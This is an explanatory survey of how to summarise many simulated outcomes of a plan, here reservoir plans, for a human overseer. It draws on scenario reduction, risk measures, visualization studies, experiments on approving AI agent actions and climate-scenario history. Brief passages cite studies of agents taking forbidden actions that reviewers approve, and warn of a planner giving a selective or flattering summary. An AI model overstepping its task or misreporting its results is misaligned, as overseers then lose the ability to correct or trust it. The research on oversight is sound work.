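Regret works well for Werner and colleagues' purpose. In their tests, the operators of an electricity network had to decide which power stations to switch on before they knew how much wind there would be. About five scenarios chosen by regret gave decisions that cost around 2% more than the best possible on a small network and 0.4% more on a large one. Other distances often needed 25 or more scenarios to do as well. However, regret takes a lot of computing. With 1,000 scenarios, the method has to solve 1,000 hard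 optimisation problems and 999,000 easier ones. Narrowing the list to 50 first, using a distance that takes less computing, reduced the work by a factor of 66 with almost no loss of quality. A planner that has already run both plans through the same seasons has an easier task, because its log already contains every loss it needs.

Several other methods use the same idea. *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Power System Stochastic Operation* (2024) adds the regret from using each scenario's best decision in the other, so two scenarios are close only if both decisions work well when swapped. *A scenario-cluster-based and enhanced progressive hedging algorithm* (2026) groups scenarios by a similar measure, because similar inputs can require different decisions and different inputs can lead to the same one. *KKT Atlas* (2026) builds small sets of scenarios and learns how their probabilities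 change with current conditions. A reservoir page could likewise keep the same few seasons and update their weights when the forecast changes.

Some of these methods construct new scenarios instead of keeping original ones. Constructed scenarios are fine for solving an optimisation problem, but an overseer can't look them up in the run log, so a page submitted for approval should show runs that the planner carried out.

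### Describing when a plan fails

An example of a failure shows the overseer one way the dam can fail. Scenario discovery instead looks for conditions that most of the failures share. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 2000s, and Groves and Lempert applied it to water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (2007). Bryant and Lempert (2010) is now the standard account.

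An analyst first runs a plan under many combinations of inputs and marks the runs in which it fails. An algorithm then searches for simple limits on the inputs, such as "rainfall above 300 mm and reservoir more than 90% full", that separate the failures from the other runs. Researchers call a set of limits a box. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, gives two measures of how good it is:

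$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all failures}} \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}}$$

The third criterion is how easy the description is to understand, which depends on the number of boxes and limits. For Plan A, the results might look like this:

| Description | Runs in the box | Dam failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
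|---|---|---|---|---|
| A severe or extreme storm | 400 | 40 | 100% | 10% |
| An extreme storm | 50 | 40 | 100% | 80% |
| An extreme storm when the reservoir is over 90% full | 36 | 34 | 85% | 94% |
| The same, within a week of another storm | 20 | 20 | 50% | 100% |

The last description misses half of the failures, even though it sounds the most precise, so an overseer who relied on it would think the dam safe in many seasons when it isn't. The first includes every failure but would cause far too many false alarms. "The dam failed only in extreme storms, and in 40 of the 50 seasons that had one" is probably the best sentence for the page. It is short, gives both measures, and shows the overseer what to ask the engineers about.

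The most widely used algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box containing all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the edge of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. It then tests whether adding any slices back would help. Each cut leaves a smaller box, and the analyst chooses one based on how much coverage they are willing to give up for density. The main alternative, classification and regression trees (CART), repeatedly splits the runs in two. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often achieves better coverage and density, but it can need too many regions for people to understand the result.

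More complicated boundaries don't necessarily help. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) used artificial data with known shapes to compare PRIM and CART with a newer algorithm that can draw slanted boundaries. The newer algorithm didn't do better. A slanted boundary would also be harder to explain, since it might combine rainfall, water level and soil moisture into one score.

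If a log records hundreds of inputs, a scenario discovery algorithm that searches them all for something 40 failures have in common may find a coincidence. The planner should therefore test the resulting description on fresh runs and report its coverage and density on those runs.

The method also doesn't estimate how likely the conditions are. It was designed for problems in which people disagree about the probabilities, so analysts often spread their runs over the whole range of inputs, regardless of likelihood. If the planner did this, finding an extreme storm in 50 of 10,000 runs wouldn't show how often such storms occur, even in the simulator. Plan A's runs avoid this problem because their weather follows the simulator's probabilities.

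### Typical examples and what they miss

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, use two kinds of example to describe a large dataset. Prototypes are typical examples, and criticisms are examples of what the prototypes fail to represent. To find both, their program uses a similarity function *k*, which is high when two items are alike. It chooses prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset, then calculates for every item *x*

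$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j)$$

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are all the items and *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are the prototypes. A large positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent items like *x*, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent them. The criticisms are the items with the largest values in either direction, and the program also favours a varied selection.

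In slides with the same title, Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the results of a pilot study in which four people sorted animal pictures into groups, such as breeds of dog. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with random examples and 56% with all the pictures. They took 1.37 minutes per question with prototypes and criticisms, compared with 1.04 with prototypes alone. Because there were only four participants and the answers varied widely, this is only a hint that criticisms help.

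Adding criticisms to a summary doesn't guarantee that it will include the dam failure. If the similarity is 1 for runs with the same kind of outcome and 0 otherwise, five prototypes for Plan A are four runs without flooding and one with flooded farmland. Flooded farmland is 20% of the prototypes but 15% of the log, so its value in the formula for choosing criticisms is −0.05. Flooded streets have a value of 0.026, and dam failure has a value of 0.004, the closest to zero of the four kinds. The dam failure would be the last criticism chosen, because the formula, like the SelfReflect measure, doesn't account for how harmful an outcome is.

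The same remedy works here. Multiplying the size of each value by the outcome's loss gives dam failure a score of 8, compared with 1.3 for flooded streets and 0.5 for flooded farmland.

### The average of the worst runs

A single number can also draw attention to the tail. To get the average of the worst 1% of runs, take the 100 runs with the highest losses. For Plan A they are the 40 dam failures and 60 runs with flooded streets:

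$$\frac{40\times 2000 + 60\times 50}{100} = 830$$

Plan B's worst 100 runs are 2 dam failures and 98 runs with flooded streets, and their average loss is 89. This average therefore distinguishes two plans that have the same 99th-percentile loss. In finance, it is called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk.

This figure is less stable than the median because it depends on a few runs. With 40 failures, Plan A's long-run figure could be from about 610 to 1,110, given chance variation. Plan B's could be from about 55 to 190, so the difference between the plans is still clear.

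The average loss is useful alongside example runs but is a poor substitute for them. No run has the average loss of 830, and a plan with 100 moderately serious floods could have the same average as one with 40 disasters. An overseer might accept the first plan and reject the second, so the page should give the number of dam failures as well as the average.

### Should disasters get extra space?

If a page shows one run of each kind, a quarter of its examples are dam failures, which happened in 0.4% of Plan A's runs. The case for this is that proportional examples would be nearly useless, since a page would need 250 of them to include one failure. The overseer also has more to learn from a failure, because people near the reservoir already know what a dry season is like, but few know how much warning there would be before the dam gave way.

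The objection is that readers may judge how often an outcome happens by how much space it gets. Researchers in stochastic programming have had a similar dispute about choosing scenarios for computers. In 2009 Morales and colleagues proposed comparing scenarios by their costs under the plan that is best for average conditions. According to Werner and colleagues, Bruninx and Delarue objected in 2016 that such a plan copes badly with extremes, so extreme scenarios look unusually costly and the method selects overly cautious sets. But in Werner and colleagues' tests on the small network, the 2009 measure led to better decisions than Bruninx and Delarue's alternative whenever the set had more than one scenario.

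Stating each chosen run's weight answers most of the objection. Scenario reduction already supplies these weights, and Römisch draws each chosen scenario as a line whose thickness shows its weight. A written summary can put "40 of 10,000 runs" beside the account of the dam failure. Only experiments with people can show whether readers take enough notice of such a figure.

Weights can also mislead if the groups are too broad. If the summary includes two runs for Plan A, the season without flooding has a weight of 9,960 and the dam failure has a weight of 40. But 1,760 of those 9,960 seasons did have flooding, so a reader who calculated the mean loss from these weights would get about 9.0 instead of 11.62. With one run for each of the four kinds of season, the weights match the counts in the log and the reader can calculate the mean exactly. Real floods of the same kind would vary in severity,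 so the summary would also need the range of losses in each group.

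## Do people decide better from a story, a range or sample runs?

A writer can calculate which runs represent a plan but needs experiments to learn what readers conclude from them. Researchers have compared ways of presenting the same distribution, mostly for everyday topics such as bus times and hurricanes. More recently, they have studied how people respond to AI explanations and to agents that ask for approval.

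### One outcome at a time

An error bar marks a range around an average, often the range that covers 95% of outcomes. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested an animated alternative. Each frame shows one random outcome, and a new frame appears every 0.4 seconds.

In one study, 288 online workers saw either animations of sample outcomes, error bars or violin plots, which are wider where outcomes are more common. All three showed amounts of chemicals in vials of sea water. The workers estimated how often a vial would contain more of chemical B than of the others.

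| Comparison | True answer | Average error, animation | Average error, violin plot | Average error, error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A | 59% | 11 points | 37 points | 38 points |
| B above A | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B above A | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| B above A, amounts correlated | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B above both A and C | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

Many people who saw static plots gave answers below 50% even though B had the higher average. For questions about a single chemical, the three displays usually worked about equally well. The animation was worst for estimating an average when outcomes varied widely. Its error was 9.6 units, compared with 2.1 for the error bar, which marks the average directly.

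The static plots drew each chemical separately and so couldn't show the correlation, which partly explains the result for correlated amounts. Separate tables for two reservoir plans have the same fault. When both plans are tested on the same 10,000 seasons, Plan B has the lower loss in only 38, or 0.4%. A reader who had only the separate tables and assumed the plans' results were unrelated would calculate about 12%. The page should therefore show how both plans did in the same seasons.

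Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that the best display for any specific question is the answer itself. An overseer who wants to know how often Plan B does better can read "38 of 10,000". Sample outcomes are more useful for questions the writer didn't anticipate, but they are a poor guide to rare events. Participants saw a median of 89 frames before answering, and 89 random runs of Plan A would usually include no dam failure.

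### Dots for a decision

A display that helps people estimate may not help them decide. The survey *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites an experiment in which the best displays for judging the size of an effect weren't necessarily the best for making decisions.

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) asked 408 online workers to choose when to arrive at a bus stop, up to 40 times each. Participants lost money for waiting and for missing the bus, and saw the outcome after every choice. The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff, as a share of the best possible.

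The most successful display was a quantile dotplot with 50 dots. It divides the distribution into 50 equally likely parts and draws one dot for each, so a reader can count the dots before a given time to estimate the chance of missing the bus. People using this display earned 97% of the best possible payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people given only a predicted arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent.

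Each written forecast stated one probability, such as an 85% chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. People decided nearly as well with the 60% or 99% forecasts as with a 20-dot display, but with the 85% forecasts they did little better than with no information about uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues think a single figure suits some decisions and not others, and readers can't work out the rest of the distribution from it. Similarly, the reservoir overseer can't work out the other possible losses from the 95% loss figure, which favours Plan A.

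*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) notes that each predicted arrival time in the experiment belonged to only one distribution, so a perfectly rational reader could have decided equally well from that time alone. The dots helped because they made the information easier to use. By contrast, a planner's mean loss leaves information out, since many different sets of runs have a mean of 11.62.

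Fifty dots would also mislead the reservoir overseer:

| How the run ends | Plan A: dots | Plan B: dots |
|---|---|---|
| No flooding | 41 | 30 |
| Flooded farmland | 8 | 16 |
| Flooded streets | 1 | 4 |
| Dam failure | 0 | 0 |

Plan A looks better throughout, so the page has to give the number of dam failures separately. The overseer also lacks the practice that the bus riders got, whose decisions with the best displays improved by about 5 points over the experiment. An overseer doesn't approve 40 dam plans in a row and see the result of each one right away.

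### Cones and single tracks

American hurricane forecasters publish a "cone of uncertainty", a widening band with about a two-thirds chance of containing the path of the storm's centre. The band widens because the forecast becomes less certain, not because the storm grows. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017), 179 students saw either the cone or a set of possible tracks. Afterwards, 70% of those who saw the cone agreed that the display showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw tracks. When judging the storm's size at a later point, the cone group also chose larger sizes, by about 0.7 of a step on a nine-step scale at the centre of the forecast.

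Individual tracks caused a different error, in which people overestimated the damage to places that lay on a drawn track. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two oil rigs and chose which would suffer more damage. The better answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Students chose the farther rig in only 12 of 688 trials when the nearer one lay on a track, but in 304 of 688 when the farther one did. The estimated chance of a correct choice fell from 99.7% to 64%. A third experiment, in which 35 students could also answer "equal damage", had a similar result.

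The tracks were only a sample of the paths the storm could take, so a location between two lines could be at just as much risk as one on a line. An overseer could similarly give too much weight to a run in which water reaches a particular hospital, and spend the flood budget there while ignoring a school that floods in more runs. Reporting the number of runs in which each place floods would help prevent this. Padilla and colleagues recommend showing individual tracks when people have to judge a general pattern, and being more careful when the decision concerns one point.

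Only 3% of the students in the first experiment had been through a hurricane, and the researchers explained the displays only briefly. Better instructions might reduce both errors. A page for an overseer could include a sentence saying that the runs shown are only examples.

### When the outcomes are texts

Detailed accounts of simulated events are harder to chart than bus times or storm tracks because they have no obvious scale. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who inspect many outputs from language models. The researchers cared about the typical output, the spread, the points where outputs diverge, and outliers, which matter a great deal for safety. But they had no shared way to define a distribution of texts. One had seen stories with different plots that were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether to call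 them similar.

Reif and colleagues then compared a plain list of outputs with a graph that merges shared wording and branches where outputs differ. The graph was better by 12 percentage points for judging which of two sets was more varied. With 20 outputs per set, the list was better by about 6 points for detailed questions about one set and by 10 points for comparing two sets. About 80% of participants liked the idea of having both, but the experiments didn't measure how well people did with the two together. The texts were short descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game, which are much easier to line up than accounts of a whole wet season.

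Grouping runs by how they end, as the reservoir table does, avoids part of this difficulty.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Added detail can make an event seem more probable, as the conjunction effect shows, and a fluent explanation may also make a recommendation seem more reliable. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people who predicted students' grades or adults' incomes. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

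Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that figures for the AI's uncertainty improved decisions. Neither result is a direct comparison between a story about a risk and statistics about the same risk, because the explanations gave reasons for a prediction and didn't describe a possible event.

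Three other experiments measured people's responses to right and wrong advice separately. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and mathematics problems too hard for most participants to check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) covers advice based on several kinds of data, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test.

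| Task | What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected or corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science problems | Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| Several kinds of data | Advice only | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| | Advice with explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Law school questions | Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
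| | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

In the first two tasks, one-sided explanations led people to accept more correct advice but didn't help them catch errors. On the law school questions, explanations helped with both. People answered 72.5% of those questions correctly with explanations, compared with 47% when they saw the AI's predicted probabilities instead.

One likely reason is that readers can check an explanation of a law school question against the question, while Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't verify. An overseer who has only a page about 10,000 runs is more like those participants. Arguments for and against could help that overseer because they would include the case against the planner's choice. But each figure for the science problems comes from only about 100 judgements, so the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments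 could be chance.

### Approving what an agent proposes

People often approve AI agent actions that they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved or denied an agent's actions one at a time allowed about 40% (96 of 238) of the actions that went beyond its task.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps people decide. In the study, 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests, such as a request to send a file to an approved recipient. Some requests looked harmless but broke the user's instructions because of something the agent had done earlier, such as copying private data into the file.

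| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. After statistical adjustment, the linked summary reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The experiment used only correct summaries, so it doesn't show whether the links would help a reader catch a selective one. But the agents' work had at most 12 steps, and a summary should matter more for 10,000 runs because nobody could read them all in order.

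Readers' confidence is a poor test of a summary. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing agents missed a hidden defect in 43 tasks for which they rated their confidence, and in 34 of those they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. The structured display of coding agents' plans in *Waypoint* (2026) made participants more willing to let the agent proceed (an average rating of 3.88 against 3.38), which is an improvement only if the plans deserve approval. Participants didn't rate the plans as significantly more correct, and they weren't authorising work on their own projects.

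### The case for a combined page

The evidence is strongest for frequencies. Counts reduced errors in Tversky and Kahneman's health survey question, and countable dots improved paid decisions about buses. The evidence for sample runs is more limited. They helped people compare uncertain quantities when they saw dozens of runs, more than fit on a page, and single examples distorted judgements about particular places. A few runs with their weights may help an overseer understand how a plan fails, but none of these experiments tested whether readers use such weights correctly.

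The main reason to include the worst outcomes is that a small sample of runs will usually miss them, however well people read it. It is unclear how much weight readers then give to a described disaster, but the hurricane track findings suggest that it could be too much.

There appear to be no experiments in which overseers approve or reject an AI's plan after reading about its simulated outcomes. Researchers could run one with the two reservoir plans, giving some participants a story, some a range, some the counts, and some the counts with weighted runs and worst cases. They should measure participants' estimates of dam failure as well as their choices, because someone can choose Plan B after greatly overestimating the danger of Plan A. Some of the pages should also leave out results, to test which format makes an omission easiest to notice.

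## What has climate science learned from reporting scenarios?

Climate scientists have reported large sets of simulations to governments for more than thirty years, so there is a long public record of how readers misunderstand them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews published research and issues a major report every six to eight years. Each report has to condense thousands of simulations into a summary short enough for ministers to read.

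### Scenarios and ensembles

Projections of global warming start with an emissions scenario, which sets out how much greenhouse gas people might release, given assumptions about population, technology and policy. Modellers then run an ensemble of climate simulations under that scenario to see how the climate might respond. The scenarios have no assigned probabilities, but the spread of results within one scenario gives a rough guide to how likely different amounts of warming are under that scenario.

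The newest scenarios come from the seventh round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7), in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran each scenario through 841 versions of a simple climate model. Under the "medium" scenario, in which current policies continue, median warming in 2100 is 2.9°C above 1850–1900 levels, and 90% of the results fall between 2.2°C and 3.9°C. Under the "high" scenario, the median is 3.3°C and the 90% range is 2.6°C to 4.4°C. The two medians differ by only 0.4°C, while the 90% range within each scenario spans at least 1.7°C.

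A summary can lose either layer. "Current policies lead to 2.9°C of warming" leaves out the roughly 3% of results in which warming reaches 4°C by 2100. "Warming will be between 1.1°C and 4.4°C" covers all seven new scenarios, but a reader can't tell how much of that range comes from policy and how much from physics. The reservoir example has the same two layers, because the overseer chooses the plan and the simulator draws the weather. Pooling all 20,000 runs would give a dam failure rate of 0.21%, which is wrong for both plans.

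The spread also leaves out uncertainty about anything that every simulation holds fixed. In earlier rounds, all the models received the same concentrations of carbon dioxide (CO₂), so the projected range left out uncertainty about how much CO₂ forests and oceans will absorb. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) ask most groups to start from emissions and let the model calculate the concentration. This may widen the ranges even though scientists are no less certain than before.

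### Should a scenario have a probability?

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to rank them by likelihood. Its 2001 report projected warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that combating global warming requires assessing how likely it is. Officials have to weigh the chance of harm against its size, and if experts don't give them probabilities, they will make up their own.

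Those guesses can differ a lot, even between officials who have both read the report correctly. An official who treats every value in the 2001 range as equally likely would calculate an 18% chance of more than 5°C of warming. One who thinks the middle of the range is most likely, with the likelihood falling steadily to zero at each end, would calculate about 7%.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied two months later that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Future emissions depend on elections, inventions and policies, and researchers have no repeated trials from which to estimate their chances. An expert's probability would be an opinion stated as a precise number, and officials might stop preparing for any scenario given a low one. Governments might also react to a published probability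 and change the outcome it described.

The history of one scenario shows that Schneider was right that readers would supply their own probabilities. But researchers still haven't agreed on how to produce better ones. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite recent attempts but decline to follow them, because the methods need subjective judgements that the field doesn't widely share. They do tell readers that every scenario has to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood. They also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, and they warn against treating the medium one as the most likely.

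### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The most troublesome scenario was RCP8.5, the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that modellers began using in the early 2010s. The 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) described a world without climate policy in which the population reaches 12 billion, energy demand almost triples and coal use rises almost tenfold. According to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), the scenario was roughly at the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy.

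The misleading label comes from the original paper, in which Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 a "relatively conservative business as usual case". They meant that it assumed low incomes, a high population and slow gains in energy efficiency compared with other published scenarios. Out of context, the phrase reads like a forecast of what will happen if nobody changes course.

*The high-emissions "RCP8.5" global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reported that a sizeable portion of recent climate impact studies focused on RCP8.5, and that people frequently called it "business as usual". That phrase implies that governments adopt no climate policy, that present trends continue, and that this is the most likely future, but the scenario's design supported only the first of these claims.

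For a while the second claim looked reasonable too. As McSweeney and colleagues recount, global CO₂ emissions had risen by 30% in the decade before 2011 and coal use by nearly 50%. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Growth then slowed, and over the past decade emissions have stayed closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle pathways. In 2017 Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that the return to coal in RCP8.5 was exceptionally unlikely.

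Hausfather and Peters took the criticism to a wider audience in January 2020 with a comment in *Nature*. They called the business-as-usual story misleading and wanted researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label but didn't think the change was very substantive. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on a similar article by Hausfather.

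Neither reply defends the label well. It is useful to know what very high emissions would do, just as an overseer needs to know how the dam could fail, but it was a mistake to tell readers that the world was heading for such emissions.

### Seven new scenarios

SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, set the top of the range in the IPCC's 2021 report. In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions that high had become implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. They proposed seven scenarios to replace the previous set. The figures below are from Hausfather's analysis of the final data. Emissions are negative when people remove more CO₂ from the air than they release.

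| Scenario | What happens | CO₂ in 2100, billion tonnes a year | Warming in 2100, median and 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Countries roll back climate policy | 55 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High to low | The same until mid-century, then deep cuts | −1 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Current policies continue | 34 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium to low | Stronger cuts come late | −9 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
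| Low | Cuts aim to keep warming likely below 2°C | −9 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low to negative | Warming passes 1.5°C, then large removals reverse some of it | −25 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Emissions fall as fast as is plausible | −6 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

Van Vuuren and colleagues had expected about the same range of warming, from around 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C. In SSP5-8.5, the old top scenario, emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes a year in 2100, and the same climate model gives 4.7°C of warming. Total emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about 7,600 billion tonnes in that scenario and 3,820 billion in the new top one. The total in the lowest scenario has risen from about 110 billion tonnes to 310 billion, because the world didn't make the rapid cuts after 2020 that the old lowest scenario required.

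Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path under current policies. The rest reflects how the old scenario was never particularly likely, so crediting climate policy with the whole drop at the top would exaggerate its effect. A planner could exaggerate in the same way by comparing its plan with leaving the reservoir's gates shut all season. The plan would do better in the simulator, but only against an option that no competent operator would have chosen.

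### "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission. It hadn't designed the old scenarios or the new ones, and it replied that it doesn't run models or own the scenarios it assesses.

Scientists also objected to treating a scenario as a failed prediction. In FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (2026), the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe calls scenarios "what-if" pictures of the future. Van Vuuren, who helped develop both the old and new sets of scenarios, compares them to possible arrival times for a long drive. It is sensible to allow for a traffic jam when setting out, even if the driver can later rule one out. Asked about the post, a White House spokeswoman repeated the claim that climate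 activists were wrong and Trump was right.

Critics who say that researchers overused RCP8.5 have a much better case than the post does. Trump's executive order of May 2025 cited scientists' warnings against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, and that part was correct. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that it had never been a likely outcome. Scientists still disagree about whether it was ever plausible. Three of them, on the Climate Brink blog, doubted that a tripling of emissions was particularly plausible even in 2011, though they thought a doubling was possible. Chris Smith, a co-author of the new scenarios, thinks RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible.

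Pielke writes in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that many of the same researchers have been central to scenario design for at least two decades. The field therefore relied partly on the designers of the old scenarios to produce the new ones, though this doesn't make them wrong.

The post also confused the two layers, emissions and warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues retired an emissions path but did not rule out any level of warming. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a note from the IAMC, the consortium of scenario modellers, points out that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

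### Storylines

Some climate scientists also describe the physical climate without probabilities. Shepherd and colleagues define a storyline as a physically consistent account of past events or of a plausible future, with no probability attached in advance. They leave the probability out partly because climate models share errors, so agreement between them can be misleading, and because the weather record is too short to test projections for the end of the century. They add that averaging across models can produce a climate that no model simulated, for example when the models shift storm tracks in different directions.

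Their main example is a flood in the Swiss Alps. On 8 October 2011 a cold front arrived, followed by two days of heavy snow. A warm front then brought rain from an atmospheric river, a long, narrow band of very moist air. The rain and melting snow together caused floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. The authorities later built a dyke to protect the tunnel and reshaped the river.

Shepherd and colleagues use this flood to illustrate four purposes of storylines:

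1. **Making people aware of a risk.** A blocked tunnel is easier to imagine than a one-in-a-thousand-year flood.
2. **Helping with decisions.** Engineers can start from the tunnel and work back to the combinations of weather that would block it.
3. **Separating what scientists know well from what they don't.** Warmer air carries more moisture, but it is much less certain how often the wind will drive that moisture against the Alps.
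4. **Exploring the limits of what is plausible.** The heaviest rain came from air circulating within one valley, which the forecasting models didn't capture.

Evidence for the first purpose is mixed. In 1995 a government report warned that a hurricane could flood New York's transport system, and later studies simulated floods from specific storms. The city nevertheless opened a new subway station at South Ferry in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later. The same studies did persuade the transit authority to take a cheap precaution, removing signal equipment from tunnels before the storm, which arguably let most of the subway reopen within a week instead of a month. Nobody knows whether a table of probabilities would have been more or less persuasive.

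One objection to storylines is that someone has to choose them. An engineer who wants a bigger dam can describe a flood, and an opponent can describe a drought. Both accounts may be physically sound, and without probabilities the reader has little basis for weighing them against each other. Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that storylines can seem anecdotal, but stress the physical understanding behind them. That supports each storyline without justifying the choice of one over another. They also note that people overestimate a danger they have recently experienced, so a storyline vivid enough to feel like experience could lead readers to overestimate the danger it describes.

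Choosing storylines by a fixed rule gives writers less freedom to pick a convenient case, although someone still has to choose the rule. The Swiss civil protection office prepares three storylines for every type of hazard, in order of severity. The Dutch weather service has published sets of four, which combine two levels of global warming with two patterns of wind change.

It also helps to know how the scientists built the storyline. In a 2024 review, Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues found that researchers use the term "storyline" for several different approaches, depending on their aims. Shepherd and colleagues describe some of these. One team may rerun a historical storm in a warmer atmosphere, while another may search long simulations of the future for an unprecedented storm. The second team knows how many simulated years it searched, so it could at least report how often the model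 produced a similar storm, while the first team has no such count.

### What readers make of "likely"

The IPCC gives some everyday words fixed meanings. These are its main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

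A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Scientists can therefore have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or low confidence in any estimate of its probability.

Readers who skip the likelihood terms in climate projections can miss a large change in certainty. McSweeney and colleagues give the IPCC's warming projections for the last two decades of this century under the old high-emissions scenarios. The 2013 report projected 4.3°C under RCP8.5, with a "likely" range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C. The 2021 report projected 4.4°C under SSP5-8.5, with a "very likely" range of 3.3°C to 5.7°C. The numbers are almost the same, but "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance of a result outside the range, while "very likely" allows at most one in ten.

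Readers who do notice the terms often misjudge them. In 2009 Budescu, Broomell and Por asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the intended probabilities. The volunteers took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely, so their answers were too close to 50%. Their opinions about climate change also affected their answers. Budescu and colleagues found the same bias towards 50% in a larger 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning. The participants were members of the public, so officials who work with these reports might do better.

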